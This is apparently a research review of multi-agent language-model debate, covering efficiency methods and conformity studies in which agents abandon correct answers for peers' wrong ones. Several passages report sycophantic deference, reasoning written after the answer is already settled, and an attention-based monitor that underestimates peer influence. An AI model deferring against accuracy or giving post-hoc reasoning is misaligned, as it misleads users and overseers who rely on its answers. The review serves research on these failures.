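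The score also matches human judgement poorly. Annotators rated 200 pairs of claims on a four-step scale from new to substantive repetition, and agreed with each other on 83% of them. The rank correlation between their labels and the similarity score was 0.195, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The score ranked a pair that people called a repetition above one that they didn't 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A language model that compared the claims directly had a higher correlation with the annotators' labels (0.553), but it labelled 167 of the 200 pairs new, while the annotators labelled none of them new. So the score may be useful for comparing averages over hundreds of debates, but using it to delete repeated arguments would also delete many rebuttals.

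### Is Chinese debate more repetitive?

Chinese debates scored higher than English ones (0.708 against 0.662 with the main embedding model). Chinese scored higher for all four debaters and with all three embedding models that Lai tried. But Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian scored below English with one embedding model and above it with the other two.

The Chinese gap may largely depend on it as well. When Lai translated the Chinese debates on 30 motions into English and scored them again, the gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009. The gap was 0.014 when the comparison was with English debates translated into Chinese and back, which controls for the effect of translation on wording. The human labels showed no clear gap in either direction.

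The sorted pairs support the same conclusion. Chinese claims were about twice as likely as English ones to fall in the most similar tenth (13.7% against 6.3%), but the DeepSeek model classified only 17% of the Chinese pairs in that tenth as restatements, compared with 40% of the English ones. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate, based on 100 pairs per language, that about 2.3% of Chinese claims and 2.5% of English claims are close restatements. Lai's estimate puts substantive repetition about five percentage points higher in Chinese, but it applies the same conversion from similarity to repetition in both languages, which the sorted pairs make doubtful.

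### Asking for something new

Lai tested whether similarity is related to quality by having Gemini 3.5 Flash, which took no part in the debates, score 284 English and Chinese transcripts from 1 to 10. An increase of 0.01 in similarity was associated with scores 0.16 points lower for argumentative development (whether later turns add, refine or contest reasons) and 0.10 points lower for the quality of the final arguments.

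Half of those 284 debates included an extra instruction for the speaker to introduce at least one argument, example, mechanism, affected group or trade-off that had not come up before. The instruction lowered similarity by only 0.022 in English and 0.020 in Chinese. A stricter version, in which the speaker first had to review the whole debate silently and list every argument already made, lowered it by 0.029 and 0.027 in a smaller test on ten motions.

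The marks for development rose much more, by 0.90 points in English and 0.96 in Chinese. Either small changes in similarity go with visible changes in a debate, or the judge was rewarding something else. The turns also became 24% longer in English and 30% longer in Chinese, and the instruction was nearly the same as the criterion for the development mark. The instruction may also explain part of the link between similarity and quality, since it changed both at once. Marks for engaging with the other side rose by 0.70 points in English but only 0.10 in Chinese, and the Chinese increase could be chance.

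In a preliminary test on 20 motions, Lai examined whether repetition could show when to stop a debate. The judge marked each debate after four, six and eight turns. The average mark for the final arguments was already about 8.2 after four turns, and the last four turns added no detectable improvement. But early similarity between arguments didn't reliably predict which debates would still improve, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

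### Fewer links between agents

When the question has a right answer, repetition is easier to detect. It also takes more computation, because in an ordinary debate every agent reads every other agent's message. With six agents, that means 30 message reads per round, or 12 if the agents are arranged in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours' messages.

Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, tested this ring with six copies of GPT-3.5. The ring cut input tokens by 41.5% on a set of algebra problems, and accuracy went from 64.0% to 66.0%. On school mathematics it cut them by 43.6%, with accuracy unchanged at 84.5%. Tokens fell by less than the 60% cut in messages because each agent still has to read the question. There were only 100 problems per test, and intermediate numbers of links gave 67.5% and 63.0% on the algebra set,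 so the two-point gain is probably noise, but removing most of the links did not visibly reduce accuracy.

In *GroupDebate* (2024), a program splits the agents at random into small groups. Each group debates for two rounds and sends a summary to the others, and then the cycle repeats. Compared with a full debate, this cut GPT-3.5's token use by up to 45% on arithmetic, 42.6% on school mathematics, 50.6% on general knowledge and 51.7% on competition mathematics. Reported accuracy rose by as much as 25% on general knowledge and 11% on competition mathematics, though these are the best results over several combinations of agents and rounds.

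More recent designs choose which agents communicate with each other as the debate proceeds. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) bases the choice on the agents' confidence, their past reliability and how far their answers differ. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) questions whether such methods are worthwhile and argues for giving each agent different peers at random.

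### Passing on only the answers that differ

A sparse layout cuts messages regardless of their content. *S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes redundant messages instead. In one of its examples, three agents count the laundry in an 80-room hotel. Each room has two sheets, a comforter, twice as many pillowcases as sheets and twice as many towels as pillowcases, which makes 15 pieces per room, or 1,200 in all. Agents 1 and 3 answer correctly. Agent 2 forgets to double the pillowcases and answers 720. In an ordinary debate, Agent 2 would read nearly the same correct solution twice, and Agents 1 and 3 would read each other's.

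In S²-MAD, a program extracts the final answer from each message and withholds the message from any agent that already holds or has already received that answer. Agent 2 would read one solution that reaches 1,200, and Agents 1 and 3 would read only the one that reaches 720. The agents also work in groups, as in GroupDebate. An agent that receives no differing answer skips the round, and the debate ends early if all the agents agree.

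Zeng and colleagues compared the designs using five GPT-4 agents and four rounds. Each cell shows accuracy in percent, then tokens per question in thousands.

| | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | General knowledge | Hard science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 92.8 / 0.4 | 73.0 / 0.7 | 83.7 / 0.4 | 47.2 / 2.2 |
| Vote over 40 answers | 94.3 / 15.2 | 81.0 / 27.9 | 88.4 / 15.4 | 53.0 / 90.0 |
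| Full debate | 93.3 / 50.4 | 78.7 / 70.9 | 90.8 / 61.7 | 59.7 / 109.6 |
| Sparse links | 93.0 / 24.4 | 79.3 / 59.5 | 91.5 / 48.2 | 60.7 / 97.8 |
| Groups | 94.3 / 21.4 | 76.7 / 36.8 | 87.8 / 25.3 | 62.7 / 64.6 |
| S²-MAD | 94.2 / 2.8 | 77.3 / 11.2 | 88.1 / 4.7 | 60.8 / 27.1 |

S²-MAD used 94.5% fewer tokens than the full debate on school mathematics and 75% fewer on hard science. Zeng and colleagues reported an accuracy loss below 2%, but the loss on general knowledge was 2.7 points. The group design lost 3 points on general knowledge, so its earlier gains with GPT-3.5 did not carry over to the stronger model. Sparse links kept their accuracy but cut token use by only 11% to 22% outside school mathematics.

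The large savings partly reflect how wasteful the full debate was. On both mathematics sets, a vote over 40 answers scored higher than the full debate with less than 40% of its tokens. A fairer comparison for S²-MAD would be a vote using the same number of tokens, or about seven answers on school mathematics. On hard science, however, S²-MAD beat the 40-answer vote by almost eight points with less than a third of the tokens, so the exchange itself seems to have helped. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller advantage for debate on the same benchmark.

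Removing duplicates may also remove useful information. In a test on school mathematics with GPT-3.5, S²-MAD scored 85.6% using 4,730 tokens per question, compared with 87.6% using 13,400 without the filter. This is possibly because an agent that reads each answer only once can't tell how many peers support it. When two agents reach the same answer by different reasoning, the filter also keeps only one version. The difference in scores is small, though, and might not hold up in a larger test.

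The filter compares short answers, which the policy debates in Lai's experiment don't have. Zeng and colleagues also tried comparing whole messages by cosine similarity. On competition mathematics with GPT-4o mini, treating messages as duplicates above a similarity of 0.40 gave 74.5% accuracy and used 94.7% fewer tokens than the full debate, which reached 72.3%. With a threshold of 0.96, accuracy fell to 69.0%. The messages were so similar in form that the 0.40 threshold probably classed nearly all of them as duplicates, so the best result came from having very little debate. The best threshold also differed between test sets, so a designer would have to find it by trial.

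### Debating only when needed

Much of the saving in S²-MAD comes from skipping the debate when the agents' first answers agree. On school mathematics, GPT-4 agents usually agreed at once, so their five first answers, about 1,900 tokens, made up two thirds of the method's total. On competition mathematics, where they disagreed more often, the first answers made up only about a third.

*Self-Signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each agent's own confidence to decide whether it joins the debate. An agent leaves before the debate begins if its first answer contains no token to which the model assigned a very low probability. The others continue with a shortened transcript. To shorten it, the program inserts an instruction to look for points of disagreement and reads the model's attention weights, which govern how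 strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The program keeps the parts of the peers' messages that the instruction draws on most and extends them to whole phrases.

Chen, Song and colleagues measured the two steps separately with three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on a hard multiple-choice test.

| | Accuracy (%) | Tokens relative to full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 39.5 | 1.00 |
| With compression | 41.7 | 0.73 |
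| With compression and early exit | 46.8 | 0.53 |
| The same, but with phrases left incomplete | 34.5 | 0.46 |

Cutting the text into fragments did more harm than leaving the repetition in. When the agents wrote their own summaries instead and none left the debate early, accuracy stayed at 39.5% with 68% of the tokens.

The gain from letting confident agents leave suggests that debate had been leading some of them to abandon correct answers. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test used a sample of only 100 questions. In the main comparison on this benchmark, the full method scored 47%, against 45% for a vote over three answers. Its lead over the vote was larger on mathematics, but the vote was an oddly weak baseline: with a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, it averaged seven points below a single answer across all the tests. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities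 and attention weights, which rules out most commercial models.

If a debate starts only when agents disagree or have low confidence, they can agree on a wrong answer and never discuss it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, the agents agreed on a wrong answer for only 2.4% of the questions, so skipping the debate when they agreed would have missed few chances to correct an error.

### Rounds that end in dead loops

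In the most redundant debates, the agents keep replying but the discussion makes no progress. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) reports such "dead loops" between two small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models read short stories set in 75 countries, each with a relevant local rule of etiquette, and decided whether the behaviour described was acceptable. Each model gave an answer, commented on the other's and then gave a final answer. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided from the transcript.

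The first exchange raised Gemma's score from 68.9% alone to 76.7%, and Llama's from 63.7% to 66.5%. Ki and colleagues then tried up to five exchanges.

| Accuracy (%) after | 1 exchange | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 63.7 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Final answer | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

Ki and colleagues attribute Llama's decline mainly to dead loops, in which it failed to advance the discussion after several turns. They don't report how many debates this affected. The explanation also doesn't fully fit the timing, because the largest drop came with the second exchange, before a long loop could have developed. By the fifth exchange, Llama was slightly less accurate than it had been alone.

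The final answer barely changed because Gemma held steady and the larger model settled the disagreements. Alone, the larger model scored 79.2%, half a percentage point below the best debate.

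## Correct agents that adopt a wrong answer from their peers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested debates between strong and weak models. They formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which alone got 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% of general knowledge questions right. The agents first answered each question, then went through two rounds of reading each other's answers and reasoning and revising their own. Each group answered 100 questions per test, with five repetitions. The table gives the accuracy of the group's majority vote before and after the debate, in percent.

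| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
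| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense, although the debates used three times as many answers as the vote. Six of the ten groups improved on school mathematics. Most figures have a standard error of one to three points, so the small losses in groups with two or three GPT agents could be due to chance. Nearly all the large losses were in groups without GPT. In many groups, accuracy fell further in the second round, most visibly on common sense and general knowledge.

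### How a stronger majority can lose

Among groups where stronger models were in the majority, the clearest loss was in the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, which fell by about seven to eight points on every test. Mistral probably wasn't the only cause, since a group of three Llamas also lost three to four points.

Even when most agents in a group are stronger models, most of the group's answers are often wrong. If each Llama is right on 55.6% of general knowledge questions and their errors are independent, both are right on only 31%. On another 49%, exactly one is right and the vote depends on Mistral. If both Llamas start out right, the vote becomes wrong once one of them switches to a wrong answer from Mistral. In the next round, both of the other Llama's peers disagree with it.

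In some groups, the vote before the debate may also have scored higher because one model's answer often won when all of them disagreed. One GPT and two Mistrals scored 90.2% on school mathematics in that vote, although a single Mistral is right 34.2% of the time. Even if the two Mistrals were never right on the same problem, at least one of them would be right on only about 68% of the problems. The group could only have reached 90.2% if GPT's answer often won when all three disagreed. If a debate brings the two Mistrals to the same wrong answer, they outvote GPT even if it never changes its own.

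Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents. More switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the imbalance continued in the second round. They plot these changes as shares and don't list counts. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. This looks like conformity, but agents may also be the only one with the right answer more often on questions where their answers were already unstable.

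Wynn and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy, by telling the agents that they would receive a payoff of 1 for each correct answer and should maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce right-to-wrong changes, and in many cases they increased. The result doesn't rule out sycophancy, because the prompt may have been too weak to overcome it. It is also weak evidence against other kinds of conformity, because an agent that treats its peers' agreement as a sign that they are right would follow them to earn the payoff.

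Researchers had seen strong models lose accuracy this way before. In *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (2023), Xiong, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 debate two weaker OpenAI models in a roundtable of up to nine rounds. On questions about cause and effect, GPT-4 scored 86.0% alone and the roundtable scored 84.8%. On questions about everyday physics, GPT-4 scored 95.2% alone and the roundtable scored 86.0%. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, which weighted all arguments equally when the models failed to agree.

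Weak arguments could change a stronger model's answer. When ChatGPT debated LLaMA 13B, a small early open model, it conceded in 40% of their disagreements about cause and effect. LLaMA had usually only stated that its option was more plausible.

### Separating peer influence from unstable answers

A correct agent may switch to a peer's wrong answer for at least three reasons. First, training on human ratings may reward agreeing with users, and the agent may defer to other agents out of the same habit. Second, the peer's argument may be false but persuasive. Third, the agent's original answer may have been unstable, so that it would have changed on a second attempt anyway.

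Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these with a reflection control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from a hard multiple-choice test. The researchers used 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time: without seeing its peers' responses (the reflection control), after seeing only their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

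Agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing peer messages. In 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases where the agent kept its answer without these messages, it switched to a peer's answer when it saw its peers' answers. In another 487, it switched only when it also saw their reasoning. The table groups the changes by the least information needed to produce them.

| Information that produced the change | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
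|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to reconsider | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Half of the right-to-wrong changes in the table (452 of 913) did not require peers. The control probably still misses some unstable answers, because an agent that keeps its answer when asked once to reconsider may change it when asked again. The 29.3% estimate of peer influence is therefore probably somewhat too high.

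Instability also depends heavily on the model and the prompt. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. On GPQA, the hard science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when prompted to answer again and 16.7% when prompted to reconsider.

Unlike Wynn and colleagues, Hao and colleagues found more corrections than new errors overall. Their agents were equally strong and had only one round of exchange. But among the agents that kept their wrong answer in the control, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer to correct them, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right.

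GPT-4o favoured the right answer when one was available. After adjustment for how many peers shared the agent's own first answer, 33.1% of wrong agents with a correct peer switched to the right answer, while 24.4% of right agents switched to a wrong one. Adding reasoning raised these rates to 40.4% and 32.1%, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged.

Full debate did not improve the group's final answer compared with reflection. The majority vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions at the start and on 77.35% after either reflection or full debate, though debate used 57% more tokens. Compared with reflection, debate made 107 majority answers right and another 107 wrong.

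### False arguments and bare assertions

Hao and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure how much more often models adopt a peer's wrong answer when a false argument accompanies it. Each prompt gave the model a correct answer as its own earlier answer and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. The peer either gave the answer alone or added a claim that it was correct, general text that did not help solve the question, or plausible but false reasoning about the question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

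| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible false reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

These rates are far higher than in an ordinary debate because the researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o was likely to be misled, so the comparison between messages is more informative. Plausible false reasoning had the strongest effect on all three models, though it was about 100 tokens longer than the general text. Persuasion can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time even without any argument.

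A model may adopt a wrong answer even when no peer gives it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared wrong answers from named speakers with wrong answers that appeared in the text without attribution. A single unattributed wrong answer moved the model in 91.6% of cases, against 51.3% for one named speaker. Six unattributed repetitions moved it in 74.7% of cases, against 62.7% for six speakers. When the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, it gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, so the mistake could not have been detected from low confidence.

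The evidence that human feedback causes deference is weaker. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) measured conformity in simulated social situations and found rates of 92% for Llama 3.3 70B, 79% for the more capable DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64% for GPT-4o mini, the least capable model tested. Because conformity didn't rise or fall consistently with capability, the paper attributes the differences to training methods, including human feedback. That is plausible, but the models also differ in training data and much else. A direct test would compare versions of one model that differ only in whether they were trained on human feedback.

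*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to measuring deference itself, though towards users rather than peers. When a user stated a fairly confident opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no working. It also gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but when the user only expressed doubt, it gave up wrong answers more readily.

### A threshold for collective bias

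Small individual tendencies can also grow as agents repeatedly read each other's answers. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describes this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Suppose there are two possible answers, scored +1 and −1, and *m* is the group's average score. After each round, the expected average is

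*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(*λz* *m*(*t*) + *h*) / *T*]

Here *λ* is the strength of conformity, *z* is the number of peers each agent reads, *h* is the agents' own leaning towards one answer, and *T* is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A small leaning can grow into a large majority when *λz*/*T* is greater than about 1.

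In an invented example, *λ* is 0.3, *h* is 0.05 and *T* is 1. If agents read no peers, 52.5% of them choose the favoured answer. If each agent reads five peers, *λz*/*T* is 1.5, and roughly 94% choose it after about ten rounds. If each reads two, *λz*/*T* is 0.6, and the share settles at 56%. In groups as small as those in most debates, random variation turns the sharp threshold into a gradual rise.

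Okawa tested this on choices with no right answer, such as the letter O or I, or whether Jane or John should take on a task. At low temperatures, groups became nearly unanimous even when their initial leaning was weak. In a more realistic test, models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. At temperatures below about 0.5, a group of GPT-3.5 judges came to favour GPT-3.5's answers within one or two rounds, and agreed less often with human judges.

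Some of this agreement would occur without conformity, because at a low temperature identical agents tend to give the same favoured answer even if they never read each other's answers. The formula predicts this too, since a small *h* divided by a small *T* can be large. The growth of the bias after the first round is therefore better evidence of peer influence than the final agreement. Conformity also varied between models. In Okawa's estimates from debates about gender-typed tasks, it was highest for DeepSeek V3 and negative for the GPT models, which would mean that the GPT models leaned slightly away from their peers.

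### Asch tests on newer models

In Solomon Asch's psychology experiments in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors on about a third of these trials. In August 2026, news reports said AI agents conform in a similar way, but the reports drew on studies of two different things.

In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) reported on a *Science Advances* paper by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues. Agents running on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families saw every other agent's choice between two meaningless options and then chose again. Most models tended to follow the majority, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement in groups of 1,000. Neither option was right, so following the majority was not a mistake, as it would be in an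 Asch test.

Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that agents adopt wrong answers from their peers. That finding comes from a follow-up preprint, *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), which adapted classic visual experiments for models that can read images. Models that were almost perfect alone became highly susceptible to a group's wrong answers. Larger models conformed less on simple tasks but remained vulnerable on tasks near the limit of their ability. A second follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), extends the idea from facts to values, arguing that following the majority can keep agents in unsafe positions they would not take alone.

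Results from other Asch tests differ on how common the effect is. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no measurable conformity in two Llama models or in gpt-oss-120B when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Llama 3.1 8B conformed on none of 120 trials. Naming the experiment changed nothing for the Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B began to conform, and when it was also given an agreeable persona it conformed on 96.7% of trials in the classic task. A model may have learned from its training text how people behave in this experiment and reproduce that behaviour when it recognises the set-up.

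*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that every frontier model it tested conformed, but mainly to answers close to its own. Distant answers had a negligible effect. Ten peers often had no more influence than five, and sometimes less, which doesn't fit Okawa's formula, in which influence is proportional to the number of peers. If models do conform mainly to nearby answers, slightly wrong answers are a greater concern in debate than obvious errors.

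### Hiding names, working alone first and adding a dissenter

One proposed remedy is to remove names from messages, so that agents can't defer to a peer because of its status. Status seems to matter, since Dolan reports that models conformed more to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots". But if unattributed text can influence a model more than a named speaker does, anonymity will remove only part of the effect. Agents can also see how many peers gave each answer, even without names.

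Another remedy is to have each agent work through the question again before it reads the other agents' answers. The closest test is the reflection control in Hao and colleagues' experiment, which matched the full debate's accuracy with about a third fewer tokens. It doesn't show whether reworking a problem makes agents harder to mislead. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* offers some support for the idea that it does, since most of the effect of user pressure on Claude Haiku 4.5 came from replies without visible working. However, the model may have skipped the working when it was already going to agree.

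Assigning one agent to disagree could keep the group from appearing unanimous. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed this role, and found that Llama 3 8B lost accuracy when the other participants all gave the same wrong answer but not when their answers varied. The benefit may be small when a strong majority is wrong. When Hao and colleagues gave an agent four peers and varied how many were right, its accuracy was 5.6% with none, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. An assigned dissenter may help less than the one correct peer did in this test, because an agent told to disagree will often argue for a wrong answer.

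Hao and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged independent judgment. They first used the answer key to find agents whose answers were correct and stable without peers, then gave the prompt to the 20% of these agents most at risk of switching. This cut harmful switches by 13.6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Without the answer key, they could predict which agents were likely to switch, but not whether the switch would help. In that case, the prompt suppressed corrections as well as errors, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

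### Choosing whom each agent reads

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a small program to choose which peers each agent reads. After every round, the program measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One part then selects the messages to pass on, and another adjusts how random each agent's next reply will be. The program learns by trial and error from whether the debate ends with the right answer, and the language models don't change. The table gives average accuracy in percent, then thousands of tokens per question, for this method and for ordinary debate.

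| | Ordinary debate | Regulated debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 65.3 / 33.5 | 72.3 / 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | 65.5 / 24.3 | 73.7 / 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mathematics | 49.3 / 29.8 | 62.6 / 21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, other questions | 61.7 / 22.4 | 68.3 / 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 51.1 / 28.5 | 58.4 / 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, other questions | 72.0 / 22.4 | 78.7 / 11.5 |

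With Qwen, regulated debate also beat a vote over 16 answers, which scored 66.6% on mathematics and 66.9% on the other questions, and it used fewer tokens. These are the largest gains of any remedy here. They are surprising because the program is given how similar the answers are but not which are right, though it can learn from training which agents tend to be reliable. Wu and colleagues don't compare regulated debate with voting when the agents are Claude or Gemini. They also measure final accuracy, not how often agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so it isn't certain that less conformity explains the gains.

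Mixing model families is another option. In Okawa's three-agent groups, the average score after the debate ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when all three agents were the same model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3. Wynn and colleagues' results suggest that the models should also be of similar strength, since several of their mixed groups did badly. Xiong and colleagues also found that pairs of unequal strength never beat their stronger member, while ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, each right on about 79% of common sense questions, reached 81.6% by debating.

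### A trading simulation

Prompts that discouraged agreement had little effect in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026). Agents with different specialities, such as company valuation or price patterns, proposed share portfolios, criticised each other's proposals and revised their own. The researchers then calculated how the portfolios would have performed using real market data from 2021 to 2025.

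In a five-round debate, four agents first proposed holding between 10% and 50% of the money in cash. By the last round, they all proposed between 55% and 61%. Their proposals converged most at the first revision, before a controller that adjusted how combative the agents were could have much effect. Even with aggressive prompts against convergence, the agents ended up with similar, cash-heavy portfolios.

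One intervention did raise the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14 across 35 market scenarios. When two agents' portfolios became too similar, the system repeated the revision with a strict instruction to change no more than 10% of the portfolio. With a third agent in the debate, the gain fell to 0.04, which could be chance. The 0.14 gain could also be chance, because the researchers tested several interventions on several financial measures.

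The cap also works by limiting how much the debate can change the agents' proposals. With a cap of zero, their independent proposals would stay the same and could be averaged without any debate. In the same simulation, having three agents critique and revise their proposals for one round reduced risk, but returns tended to be lower than with a simple average of their first proposals.

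## What agreement is worth after agents have read each other

When three agents reach the same answer independently, their agreement is evidence that the answer is right. If one of them adopted it after reading the others, the agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose three agents answer questions with two options, and each is right 60% of the time. Working independently, they all agree on 28% of the questions, and the shared answer is right on 77% of those. If they instead debate, and the agent in the minority always switches to the majority's answer, they agree on every question, but the shared answer is right only 65% of the time. On the questions where they initially disagreed, it is right 60% of the time, which is no better than asking one agent.

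Batra and colleagues measured how much independence agents lose in debate. They used three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In each debate, three copies of one model gave first answers and then debated for three rounds. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral and policy choices, and safety. Of these, 1,700 had a reference answer, which for safety questions was the expected behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. The reflection control ran for the same number of rounds without peer messages.

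### Answers settled before the reasoning

An agent that changes its answer normally writes some reasoning before stating the new answer. To find out when it had settled on that answer, the researchers went back to the point where it had read the round's messages but written nothing, and made it answer immediately. They did this for every changed answer on questions with fixed options. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the forced answer matched the new answer.

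| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 65.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 |
| Reflection | 22.3 | 35.4 | 12.6 |

When agents changed their answers during debate, about half to two thirds of the time they already favoured the new answer before writing any argument for it. A reader of the transcript could easily mistake that argument for an independent check of the peer's answer.

The peers' reasoning may have persuaded the agents as they read it, so they were not necessarily copying blindly. Batra and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the messages. With Qwen, messages containing only the peers' answers multiplied the odds of a peer's answer over the agent's own earlier one by 1.8, and messages containing only the reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. The early decision was also easy to disturb. Inserting Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced answer cut the gap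 between debate and reflection from 43 percentage points to under 5, though neutral filler text made little difference.

Labels mattered as well as content. When the researchers swapped labels so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own earlier answer, the odds that the agent would give the answer in that text rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Saying that a peer had a strong track record rather than a poor one multiplied the odds of its answer by 1.8 to 6.7. Calling the peer a professor rather than a member of the public had a much smaller effect, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. A designer who introduces one agent as reliable may therefore get more agreement without better arguments.

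This influence is also hard to detect from inside a model. Blocking every attention path from the peers' messages removed all of their measured effect in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% in Qwen, where most layers carry earlier text forward by another mechanism. A monitor that measured only attention could underestimate how much such an agent depends on its peers.

### Counting independent voters

A majority vote corrects errors only if the voters make different ones. To measure this, score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r* be the correlation between two agents' scores. If one agent's score has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent scores has variance *v*/*n*, while the average of three correlated scores has variance *v*(1 + 2*r*)/3. Setting these equal gives the number of effective independent voters:

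*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*r*)

With *r* at 0.2, three agents are worth 3/1.4 = 2.14 independent voters. With *r* at 0.95, they are worth 3/2.9 = 1.03.

Batra and colleagues ran twelve rounds of debate on 600 of the questions and applied the formula to those on which the agents' first answers differed. By the end, three debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting agents. Solving the formula for *r* gives correlations of about 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. After the final round, roughly 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups.

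A value near 1 means that the number of agents who agree at the end is almost no evidence of whether they are right. The debate can still have improved the answer. In the example at the start of this section, the three agents count as one voter after the debate because they are always right or wrong together, but their shared answer draws on three first answers and is right 65% of the time instead of 60%.

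The final answers in the main three-round runs show the same pattern. The table gives differences in percentage points. It covers questions that had a reference answer and fixed options, and for which every agent gave a readable answer.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

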